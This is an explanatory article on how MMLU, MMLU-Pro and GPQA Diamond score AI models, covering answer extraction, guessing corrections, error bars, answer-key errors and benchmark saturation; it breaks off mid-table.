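# Saturated knowledge tests for AI models: what scores on MMLU, GPQA and similar exams do and do not show

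## How a knowledge test turns answers into a score

Knowledge tests for AI models are exams whose answers a computer can mark. Researchers and companies use them to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two of the best known are Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) and GPQA Diamond. MMLU dates from 2020 and covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Every question in both tests has four possible answers, and the headline result is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly.

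The strongest models now score so high on both tests that the results barely distinguish them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed GPQA Diamond from its main index in September for this reason. How much one can conclude from a score near the top depends on the choices testers made in producing it, which a single percentage doesn't show.

Developers chose exams of this kind for practical reasons. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that expert markers are too slow and too costly for the number of tests the field runs. A program marks a multiple-choice exam quickly and always by the same rule, so developers can repeat the exam on every new version of a model, and outsiders can give it to competing models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks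 from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only for answers identical to the expected one.

### One question, three ways of marking it

Take an invented science question:

> A rigid, sealed flask of air warms from 300 kelvin to 600 kelvin. What happens to the pressure inside?
>
> A) It halves.
> B) It does not change.
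> C) It doubles.
> D) It quadruples.

The test's makers marked C as correct in the answer key. The other three options are wrong answers, called distractors. A tester adds instructions and often a few solved examples (usually five for MMLU) to the question, then sends it all to the model as a prompt.

The original method for MMLU scores a model from the probabilities it assigns, so the model does not have to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an investigation by Hugging Face, the company that ran a public ranking of open models, explains the procedure. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. Suppose the flask question yields 5% for A, 5% for B, 30% for C and 10% for D. The model earns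 the point because C is the highest of the four letters. It earns the point even if the word "The" had a probability of 40%, although a model left to write would then probably have begun a sentence instead of naming a letter.

A variant compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the full text of each option. For each option, the tester adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, and may divide the sum by the number of tokens to adjust for length. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced mathematics questions, uses this calculation for models with public weights. It relies on written answers for closed models because the companies do not give access to the probabilities. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give the same reason for moving Stanford's test software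 to a simpler rule, under which the model writes a letter and the software compares it with the key.

Automatic marking makes scores comparable only if testers also use the same procedure, because these technical details can change a score considerably. Hugging Face tested LLaMA 65B, an early open model, on MMLU in three ways. It scored 63.7% when it had to write the letter, 63.6% when the software compared the probabilities of the letters, and 48.8% when the software compared the probabilities of the full answers. Prompts also affect scores. Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model scored 90.04% on MMLU with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with the ordinary five examples. When Mai and Liang tested 25 models on MMLU with prompts as uniform as the companies' interfaces allowed, some results differed from the developers' own figures by as much as 5 points.

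Current models usually reason in writing before they commit to an answer, so the software has to find the letter at the end of a long text. It usually does this by pattern matching, using a fixed text rule that is in most cases a regular expression (regex). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a typical rule. The prompt asks the model to finish with a line such as "Answer: C". The software looks for that wording first, then tries eight looser patterns, such as a letter inside a box or a letter alone at the end. It takes the last match in case the model corrected itself along the way. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, the manual for a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, an answer counts as incorrect if a required pattern is absent. A response that works through the flask problem properly but ends "so the pressure is twice as high" instead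 of giving a letter would then score zero. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), the software first tries a series of patterns, and then a small language model reads the response and extracts the letter itself. The small model's letter is used whenever it finds one.

The third way of marking uses a model grader, an AI model that judges whether another model's answer is correct. The test can then omit the answer options. The model under test sees only the question about the flask and writes, say, "it rises to twice its initial value". The grader receives that sentence and the reference answer, "it doubles", and decides whether the two agree. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching. The grader does not need knowledge of physics, and in its grading prompt for one exam, Artificial Analysis explicitly instructs the grader not to attempt the problem.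 A reference-free judge has to work out whether the response is right without a reference answer, which is usually harder. Both kinds of grader make mistakes.

### Guessing, and the room at the top

However the answers are marked, the raw score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. The chance level is the score a model would get on average by guessing at random, which is 25% with four options per question and 10% with ten. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, nominally has ten options per question, but a Hugging Face user, ekurtic, noticed in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of its questions have fewer, so its chance level is a little above 10%.

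The scale also has a ceiling, the highest score a model can reach in practice. The ceiling is below 100% if the test contains label errors, which are questions with a wrong answer key or no single correct answer, because even a model with perfect knowledge would lose marks on them. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with a numerical index and reports it in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks studied. The paper uses "stagnation" for tests on which the best models are equally hard to separate but still score far from the top.

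A simple model of guessing connects the score to what lies behind it. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with c options per question. Its expected score s is then

s = k + (1 − k)/c.

Solving for k gives k = (s − 1/c)/(1 − 1/c). For a score of 90% with four options, k = (0.90 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 87%. On an exam of 300 questions, the model would answer 260 from knowledge and guess at the other 40, getting 10 of them right by luck. With ten options, the same score gives a k of about 89%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, reports scores on its single-answer questions in this corrected form because the number of options varies between questions.

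The correction for guessing is much older than language models. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a guide for educational testers, gives it as the number right minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number wrong and C is the number of choices. He warns against taking the result at face value. The formula is based on the assumption that a candidate either knows an answer or guesses at random, which Lord (1974) called "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*.

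On the flask question, for example, someone who remembers only that heating a sealed gas raises its pressure can rule out A and B and guess between C and D. On a whole exam of such questions, this person would score 50%, which the formula converts into a k of 33%, although they know none of the answers outright. Misinformation can instead lower a score. A candidate convinced that pressure grows with the square of temperature will pick D every time and do worse than chance. Some candidates also recognise answers that they could not have produced. In Frary's example, a teacher dictates 100 words drawn from a list of 1,000, and the share that a pupil spells correctly is a fair estimate of how much of the list the pupil can spell. If the same test is made multiple choice, scores tend to rise, partly through guessing and partly through recognition, by an amount that only an experiment can establish.

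If every model answers every question, correcting for guessing spreads the scores out but leaves the ranking unchanged. To change the ranking, testers have to ask for something other than a single best answer. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) borrows six scoring schemes from education and applies them to 31 models. One is negative marking, which deducts 1/(c − 1) of a point for a wrong answer on a question with c options and nothing for an abstention, so that a blind guess gains nothing on average. It produced a ranking close to the one from plain accuracy. In elimination scoring, the model crosses out the options it believes are wrong and gets partial credit for each wrong option removed, but no credit if it also removes the right answer. This changed the ranking more than rewording the prompt did, which suggests that plain accuracy misses real differences in partial knowledge. Plain accuracy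 is still the norm, mainly because it is simple.

### The error bar on a score

A model that scores 90% on one set of questions might score 88% or 92% on another set of equal difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. For questions marked simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is

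SE = √(s(1 − s)/n).

A score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 86% to 94%. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same score would have a standard error of 0.3 points.

The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score alone. If two models each score around 90% on GPQA Diamond and an analyst compares only the totals, the gap must be about six points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Comparing the models question by question lets a smaller gap count as significant, because models tend to miss the same questions. The research group Epoch AI measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Google had reported 86.4%, and the 1.6-point difference is well within the noise.

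Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, which averages out the randomness in a model's answers but leaves the uncertainty that comes from having just 198 questions. The standard error formula gives a value of zero for a model that answers everything correctly, even though the model might miss some questions on a similar test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, argues against using the central limit theorem, the approximation behind such intervals, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula also assumes that questions are independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the formula's estimate. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

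### What a single percentage can mix

A small error bar shows that a score is precise, but it doesn't show construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. At least three different abilities can produce the same correct letter on a multiple-choice question.

A model may answer correctly by recalling a fact, such as that the pressure of a gas at fixed volume is proportional to its absolute temperature, or by remembering this very question and its answer. It may reason that 600 is twice 300, so the pressure doubles. Or it may recognise "It doubles" as the most plausible of the four options without being able to produce that answer unprompted. Chandak and colleagues give an example of this from MMLU-Pro, where DeepSeek v3 picked the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it saw the question without the options. Recall and reasoning are also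 hard to separate, since most reasoning questions require some knowledge. Bean and colleagues recommend testing that knowledge separately and adjusting the score for it, so that a missing fact is not mistaken for an inability to reason.

Carrying out an applied task is different because the solver has to work out what matters and produce a usable result. An engineer who wants to know whether a flask can safely go into a furnace has no list of options and no assurance that the gas law is the relevant consideration. The engineer must find out what pressure the glass withstands, notice that a little water left inside would turn to steam, and make a recommendation. Knowing the answer to the exam question helps, but it is a small part of the job. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

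A high exam score is therefore weak evidence of applied skill, though models may still have that skill. Testers have to measure it directly, and they increasingly do. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index contains no multiple-choice test. Its most heavily weighted parts include tasks that require changing real open-source software, and business projects that require a model to navigate thousands of files.

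## MMLU: a broad exam with errors in its answer key

MMLU was designed to replace tests that had become too easy for models. The best models passed the human score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, within a year. They roughly matched people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about a year after that test was released. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues argued in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) that existing tests missed most of the specialised knowledge that models absorb from books and websites during training. They therefore built an exam on subjects that people have to study.

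Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from undergraduate courses or from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The 57 subjects include some fields at more than one level. For example, High School Psychology resembles the American Advanced Placement exams, while Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for a licensing exam. Every subject has at least 100 test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because researchers had no standard way to score free-form answers.

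They also gave two human reference points. Workers without special training, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, got 34.5% of the questions right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8% without testing any experts. They used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions, such as about 87% on the medical licensing exam, and made an educated guess where no such score existed. This method is too rough to justify the decimal place, and since the figure combines the top candidates from many different exams, no single person is likely to reach it.

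### From 44% to 90%

The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%. Three smaller versions scored at about chance level. The largest version's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved a lot of mathematics or calculation. In one example, GPT-3 correctly spelled out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

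GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. Top scores barely rose after that, even though models were still improving. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) noted in *MMLU-Pro* that most leading models of early to mid-2024 scored between 86% and 87%. GPT-4o scored 87.4%, one point more than its predecessor, although it had improved by more than 10% on a test of competition mathematics.

Recent figures are only slightly higher. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports 90.1%, with the usual five examples, for V4 Pro, an open model released in April (Artificial Analysis, *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models*, 2026). That is less than 4 points above GPT-4's score from three years earlier, whereas scores rose by more than 42 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure is for the base version, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so current models may be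 able to score higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists MMLU among the tests on which the best systems match or exceed the human baseline.

### An audit of 5,700 questions

Some of the missing points are due to flaws in the exam. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, and published the annotated set as MMLU-Redux. The experts checked, in order, whether each question was clear and complete, whether its options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. They also searched for the question's original source and compared its answer with MMLU's, but relied on their own expertise for the final decision. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks and on government and other reputable websites.

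Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty, after weighting each subject by its size. Sampling alone makes this figure uncertain by about one percentage point either way. (The paper's text also mentions a rate above 9%, but its own table lists 338 faulty questions out of 5,700, or 5.9% before weighting.) The faults are of five kinds:

| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU | Virology (of 100) | Professional law (of 100) |
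|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 14 | 4 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 2 | 1 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 4 | 0 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 4 | 11 |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | 33 | 2 |
| All faults | 6.49% | 57 | 18 |

Virology was by far the worst subject, with faults in 57 of the 100 questions. Many of the questions with wrong keys are easy, such as one on the description of a pandemic, and Gema and colleagues suspect that the students' software misread the source textbook. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions and college chemistry had 25. In chemistry, the last part of a question that ran over several lines sometimes became option A, which pushed the original option D off the list. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing. In formal logic, one formula is marked correct and an equivalent one, which differs only in its brackets,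 is marked wrong. The annotators found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

Virology has little effect on the total score because it has only 166 of the 14,042 test questions. Professional law has 1,534 and accounts for about 30% of all the estimated faults, three times virology's share. The typical fault in law questions is that several options are defensible, and many questions omit the jurisdiction whose law applies.

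Three annotators checked the same questions in five error-prone subjects and were fairly consistent in judging which were faulty. Their agreement ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Scores and rankings without the faulty questions

For the five subjects with the most faults, Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models' scores on all questions with their scores on the sound ones alone. They dropped the faulty questions instead of marking them with a corrected key. Scores rose from 55–60% to 86–93% in virology, and from 53–65% to 64–76% in college chemistry. In professional law, however, five of the ten models scored lower on the sound questions than on the full set.

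Rankings changed too, but the paper makes the changes look larger than they were. Its main example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which rose from 16th to first in virology. The 16th place was on a public leaderboard with dozens of models, while the first place was among the ten models in the comparison. Among those ten, Llama rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 virology questions without errors remained, and the best and worst of the ten models differed by three answers.

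The other example is GPT-4's result in human sexuality, which fell from 91% to 43% when the faulty questions were removed. Removing them cannot explain the drop, because a model with 91% on the whole subject must have answered at least 85% of the 83 sound questions correctly. Something else must have differed between the two measurements, perhaps the way the software collected or read the answers. The audit is good evidence that the exam contains many bad questions, but much weaker evidence that those questions changed the order of the models.

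### The ceiling on a perfect answerer

A candidate who answers every question correctly still loses marks where the key is wrong. Losing all the faulty questions, which make up 6.49% of the exam, would leave a score of 93.5%. The actual maximum is higher, because the candidate will match the key on some faulty questions. If two options are correct and the key lists one of them, the candidate has an even chance of picking it. An unclear question may still have an obvious intended answer.

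A better formula treats each kind of fault separately:

ceiling = 1 − Σ eₜ(1 − mₜ),

where eₜ is the share of questions with fault t and mₜ is the probability that a perfect candidate matches the key anyway. Wrong keys and questions with no correct option make up 2.04% of MMLU, and m is zero for the former and close to it for the latter. The remaining faults make up 4.45%. If the candidate matches the key on half of those, the ceiling is 95.7%. If the candidate matches it on all of them, the ceiling is 98.0%.

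Even the lowest of these ceilings is above DeepSeek's 90.1%, so the model must have missed sound questions making up at least 3.4% of the exam, give or take the uncertainty in the audit. Its 90.8% on MMLU-Redux suggests the same if DeepSeek left out the faulty questions as Gema and colleagues did, though the comparison is loose because MMLU-Redux gives every subject equal weight. Errors in the answer key limit how high scores can go, but they do not account for all of the gap between DeepSeek's score and 100%.

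Within a single subject, models can score above the simple ceiling. The formula 1 − e gives 43% for virology, and all ten models in the comparison scored at least 55%. A score above the ceiling has three possible explanations:

- The model may have memorised the key, including its mistakes, because the questions leaked into its training data.
- It may share an error with the people who wrote the key, for instance if both relied on the same outdated textbook or fell for the same common misconception.
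- The estimate of e may be too high for the purpose, either because the annotators misjudged some questions or because they counted faults that don't cost a good candidate the point.

In virology, the last explanation is enough. Only 37 of the 100 questions had a wrong key or no correct option, so a candidate who matches the key on all the others can score at most 63%.

Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in professional law and formal logic, which they call possible evidence of memorisation. This evidence is weakened by the fact that most of the faulty questions, 11 of 18 in law and 9 of 13 in formal logic, have several correct options, so a competent model can match the key without having seen it. Questions with a plainly wrong key would make a better test, because a well-informed model should almost never match the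 key on them. Frequent matches would suggest memorised keys or shared errors.

### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Fourteen experts checked 5,700 questions by hand, and more than 8,000 remain unchecked. Two later projects use models' results to choose which questions people should check first.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from an assumption behind every average score, namely that a single number can sum up a model's ability. They show that this implies a standard model from educational testing, the Rasch model, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

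P = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The probability rises with ability on every question, so success on one question should never be correlated with failure on another. Suppose the answer key wrongly listed B for the flask question. Strong models would answer C and lose the point, while some weak models would guess B and gain it. Results on that question would then be negatively correlated with results on the rest of the exam. Truong and colleagues calculate each question's average correlation with all the others and send the 50 questions with the lowest averages to human reviewers.

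They tried this on nine sets of questions. It worked best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the reviewer found a real flaw in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%). Many of these flaws were in the marking rather than the question. For example, a program rejected "$7.00" because the answer key listed "$7".

Results on MMLU varied by subject. In a set of five subjects that included college chemistry and abstract algebra, reviewers confirmed errors in 31 of 50 questions. MMLU-Redux annotators had found faults in about 8% of questions in those subjects, so a random 50 would have included about four. Two medical professionals confirmed errors in 6 of 50 questions in clinical knowledge and the same number in professional medicine. In one of these, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. In high school mathematics, the reviewer confirmed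 only 2 errors. A low count can simply mean that a subject has few faulty questions.

Stanford HAI presents the same numbers as the percentage of invalid questions in each benchmark, up to 42% for GSM8K. It appears to have misread counts out of 50 questions, and those 50 were the most suspicious in each set.

The method needs a varied group of models, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method can also flag a sound question if the question requires a skill that the rest of the exam doesn't measure.

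Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look more directly for questions that stronger models miss more often. They used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. MMLU was not among them. Their formula gives each question its own curve:

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The values c and d are the success rates that the curve approaches at very low and very high ability. Land and Bikel fit each curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second version fits better, the strongest models are converging on an answer that the key marks as wrong.

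This method flagged 874 questions. Excluding subjective questions, which have no objectively better answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a wrong label. Of all 874, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. These percentages are not directly comparable with Truong and colleagues' because most of the verdicts came from an AI model, GPT-5.4, which assessed other strong models' arguments for and against the answer key. Land and Bikel checked the top of the list by hand and found the verdicts mostly sound. Still, a method that looks for disagreement between strong models and the key is likely to do well when another strong model judges the results.

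The flagged questions are also the better test for memorisation. Land and Bikel examined six reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers. On flagged questions that asked for the better of several responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. This may be because the labels were in its training data or because its developers tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, and the answers alone don't show which.

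### MMLU-Pro: more options and harder questions

Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to show differences between models that MMLU no longer revealed. They gave MMLU to eight small models and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. They then added problems from a science education website and from two existing sets of university-level questions, TheoremQA and SciBench. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong answers, which brought each question from four options to ten. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 subject areas.

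Both main changes can introduce errors. A filter based on models' scores tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because low scores make them seem difficult. And a model asked to write six new wrong answers may write a right one. Wang and colleagues therefore had experts check the keys, then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find distractors that might be correct and had experts review those too. Among the questions taken from MMLU, they found 350 wrong keys, 385 unsuitable or incomplete questions and 1,953 supposed distractors that were correct or too close to the correct answer. They deleted such distractors, which is why some questions have fewer than ten options.

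The new test initially worked as intended. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, a gap of nine points, compared with one on MMLU. Changing the prompt's style moved scores by about 2 points, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. Reasoning in writing before answering raised GPT-4o's score by 19 points but gave most models no advantage on MMLU. This suggests that the new questions depend less on recall. However, the extra answer options don't rule out clues in their wording.

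Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's original errors survived the review and remain in MMLU-Pro. Other benchmarks have since copied MMLU-Pro's answer keys. JudgeBench, a test of models used as graders, takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro. Land and Bikel's method flagged 14 of the 97 questions it could analyse from that set.

MMLU-Pro's advantage lasted less than two years. In early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the 15 best models on its public leaderboard scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place. A score near 90% on 12,032 questions has a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the test still separates the first model from the fifteenth. But ten of the 15 scored between 87.0% and 87.8%, which is too close for their order to mean much.

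## GPQA Diamond: expert-written questions and the measurement of saturation

For GPQA, released in November 2023, David Rein, Betty Li Hou and six colleagues paid specialists to write new questions, whereas the students who compiled MMLU collected exam questions that were already online. The name stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, because the team wanted questions that clever people outside the field could not answer even with a search engine. The full set has 448 questions, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test. Testers usually report results on the 198-question Diamond subset.

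### Writing and checking the questions

One of the test's makers explains the process and its costs in a blog post hosted by NYU. A specialist wrote each question, and two other specialists in the same field tried to answer it. The question was revised once, after the first specialist's attempt. Three non-experts, highly skilled people from other fields, also tried it, with unrestricted use of the web. The experts earned almost $100 an hour. Each question took roughly two hours of paid work: 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each expert checker and 20 for each non-expert. The non-experts actually averaged more than 35 minutes per question, partly because correct answers earned them large bonuses. The project cost about $120,000, not counting the author's own salary.

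The non-experts got 34% of the questions right. Guessing alone would have got 25% right, so correcting for guessing gives a k of just 12%. The questions are "Google-proof" in the sense that half an hour of searching gained the non-experts very little. The relevant facts may still be on the web, or in the text on which developers train language models, even if the non-experts usually failed to find them and piece them together in that time.

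The experts agreed with the answer key on 65% of the questions. The makers then read every expert response that differed from the key, and in 25% of those cases the expert had explicitly described making a mistake. Counting these as agreement gives

0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74,

which is the source of the 74% that often appears beside the 65%. The remaining 26% is an upper limit on the share of bad questions. Some of it must come from experts who were wrong about a sound question and never said so, since two specialists in the same subfield can know quite different things.

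### Why the human scores do not apply to Diamond

A question had to meet two conditions to enter Diamond. First, either both experts answered it correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Second, no more than one of the three non-experts answered it correctly (Vals AI, *GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

The makers thus used these people's answers to choose the questions, so the same answers cannot also measure how well people do on the chosen questions. Suppose every question in the pool were sound and each expert had a 70% chance of answering any of them correctly. If the makers kept only the questions both experts got right, those experts would have a perfect score on the selected set, but two new experts of equal ability would still average 70%. For non-experts, the selection lowers the score. If all three guessed blindly, they would average 25% on the whole pool but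 only 17% on the questions that at most one of them got right.

Artificial Analysis' results page, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, gives human scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on the 198 Diamond questions. The 65% comes from the complete pool of questions before filtering. The 34% cannot be a Diamond score, because the selection rule allows the original non-experts at most one correct answer in three, or about 33%.

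A model that scores 96% on Diamond appears to beat PhD-level experts, who scored 65%, by 31 points. But the experts answered questions from a pool in which up to a quarter may have been defective, and the budget allowed them about 15 minutes per question. Diamond excludes most of the questions that experts disputed. A fair comparison would need new experts, who had no part in selecting the questions, to answer the Diamond set under stated conditions.

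### From 39% to 96%

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out. On Vals AI's leaderboard, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.3%, and o1, OpenAI's first full model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 73.2%. Its successor o3 reached 84.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.7% in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.5% in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest result on Artificial Analysis' page, 96.3%, and scored 96.1% at another setting.

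Vals AI has archived GPQA Diamond and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis still publishes scores for it, but outside its main index. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the test "clearly saturated" in May. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, dates the saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after release. He thinks it lasted a long time for a benchmark designed before reasoning models existed, and credits the expensive checking by experts.

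A model's score can now differ more between testers than the leading models' scores differ from each other. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.4% in tests by Vals AI and 95.3% in tests by Artificial Analysis. Vals AI reports 80.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four points below Epoch AI's result, although Vals AI tested an experimental release. Only 1.5 points separate first place from fifth on Vals AI's leaderboard.

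### How close 96% is to the ceiling

According to the NYU post, some Diamond questions likely contain mistakes, and between 74% and 100% of them are sound, probably near the top of that range. A flawed question could enter Diamond if the experts matched the answer key for the wrong reasons.

A rough calculation shows how often that might happen. In the worst case, 26% of the pool was bad. If experts matched the key on bad questions only by luck, a quarter of the time, they must have answered about 79% of the sound questions correctly to reach 65% overall. Both experts would match the key on about 6% of the bad questions and 62% of the sound ones. Bad questions would then make up around 3% of those that passed, or six or seven of the 198. The true share could be higher if experts tend to make the same plausible error as the writer.

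Land and Bikel arrive at a similar number using a different method, which looks for questions that stronger models miss more often than weaker ones. They fitted curves to 165 Diamond questions and flagged six as possible label errors. Unlike their other flags, these six have no verdict on whether the answer key is wrong, because Land and Bikel considered the questions too hard to judge without specialists. If all six keys were wrong and every other question were sound, a perfect candidate would score 97.0%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% is within two questions of that.

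As on MMLU, however, a good candidate can still answer some flawed questions correctly. The NYU post discusses a physics question that attributes a set of operators to a quantum state, when strictly they belong to a process acting on the state. One of the experts who checked the question pointed this out, but too late for the single round of revision. A physicist who later found another error in it told the author that the intended answer was still recognisable. The Diamond rule favours flawed questions whose intended answer is still recognisable, because a question was included only if experts' answers matched the key. A strong model should match the key on these questions too, so the real ceiling may be above 97%.

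The post also argues that once scores pass the ceiling, further improvement increasingly means that models have become better at guessing the question writers' mistakes, not better at science. With only about seven questions left to gain on Diamond, and perhaps as many faulty ones, nobody can tell from the total score whether the next point reflects better science or better guessing.

### Better reasoning or more specialised knowledge

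There are two explanations for the rise from 39% to 96%. Vals AI describes the questions as requiring "deep understanding and reasoning rather than fact recall or search", which would mean that models have become better at scientific reasoning. *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark*, an opinion piece in From the New World, argues that the test shows information retrieval beyond what search engines can do.

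The way the makers selected the questions supports the second view more than the test's reputation suggests. The non-experts were intelligent, motivated and trained in research, so they presumably reasoned roughly as well as the experts, but they lacked knowledge of the field. Keeping the questions that experts can answer and such non-experts cannot therefore tends to favour questions that depend on specialised knowledge.

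One GPQA Diamond question that Vals AI publishes with its prompts gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks how far apart their energies must be for an experimenter to distinguish them. To answer it, a candidate has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and that the uncertainty is roughly a known constant divided by the lifetime. The rest is one division and a comparison of the options. Careful reasoning doesn't help a candidate who doesn't know the relation. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, has described the test similarly as combining a lot of knowledge with "a bit of reasoning".

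A model can also do well on Diamond without writing out its reasoning. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that reads a question with its options and picks one directly. Jev scored 78.3%, twice GPT-4's original score, while seven reasoning models that could think in writing for as long as they needed averaged 88.3%. Jev's score isn't a measure of pure recall, since a model can do some computation internally, the options may give hints, and it may have seen some of the questions in training.

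Reasoning clearly contributes something too. Burnham points to the jump in scores when o1 appeared. Vals AI also lists several models with extended reasoning on and off, a comparison that holds their knowledge roughly constant. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% with extended reasoning and 79.5% without, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 84.3% and 65.2%. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower with extended reasoning (76.5%) than without it (81.6%). Even with the feature off, models were prompted to explain their steps, so these differences probably understate how much reasoning contributes.

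The evidence suggests that knowledge accounts for most of a current score, and reasoning accounts for a smaller part that varies by model.

### An index of saturation

"Saturated" has so far been a judgement that each tester makes by eye. Akhtar and colleagues turn it into a calculation. They take the five best scores, s₁ to s₅, and estimate the standard error of the gap between first and fifth place:

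SE_Δ = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/n_eff).

Here n_eff is an effective number of questions, for which they use the square root of the real number, √n. The gap divided by its standard error gives a ratio R, and the saturation index S follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_Δ

S = exp(−R²).

If the five best models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is 0.7 or above, and very high when it is 0.9 or above.

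On Vals AI's final leaderboard for Diamond, the top score (s₁) is 95.45% and the fifth-highest (s₅) is 93.94%, a difference of three questions out of 198. With 198 questions, the standard error of the difference (SE_Δ) is 8.4 points. R is then 1.5/8.4, or 0.18, and the saturation index is 0.97, which is very high.

Because of the square root, the index treats Diamond as an exam with 14 questions instead of 198, which raises the standard error of a 95% score from about 1.5 points to 5.8. The table shows the index with the square root and with the real number of questions. The first row uses the Diamond scores that Akhtar and colleagues list, from when xAI's Grok 4 led. The MMLU row is an invented example with a two-point gap.

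| Benchmark | First and fifth score | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|
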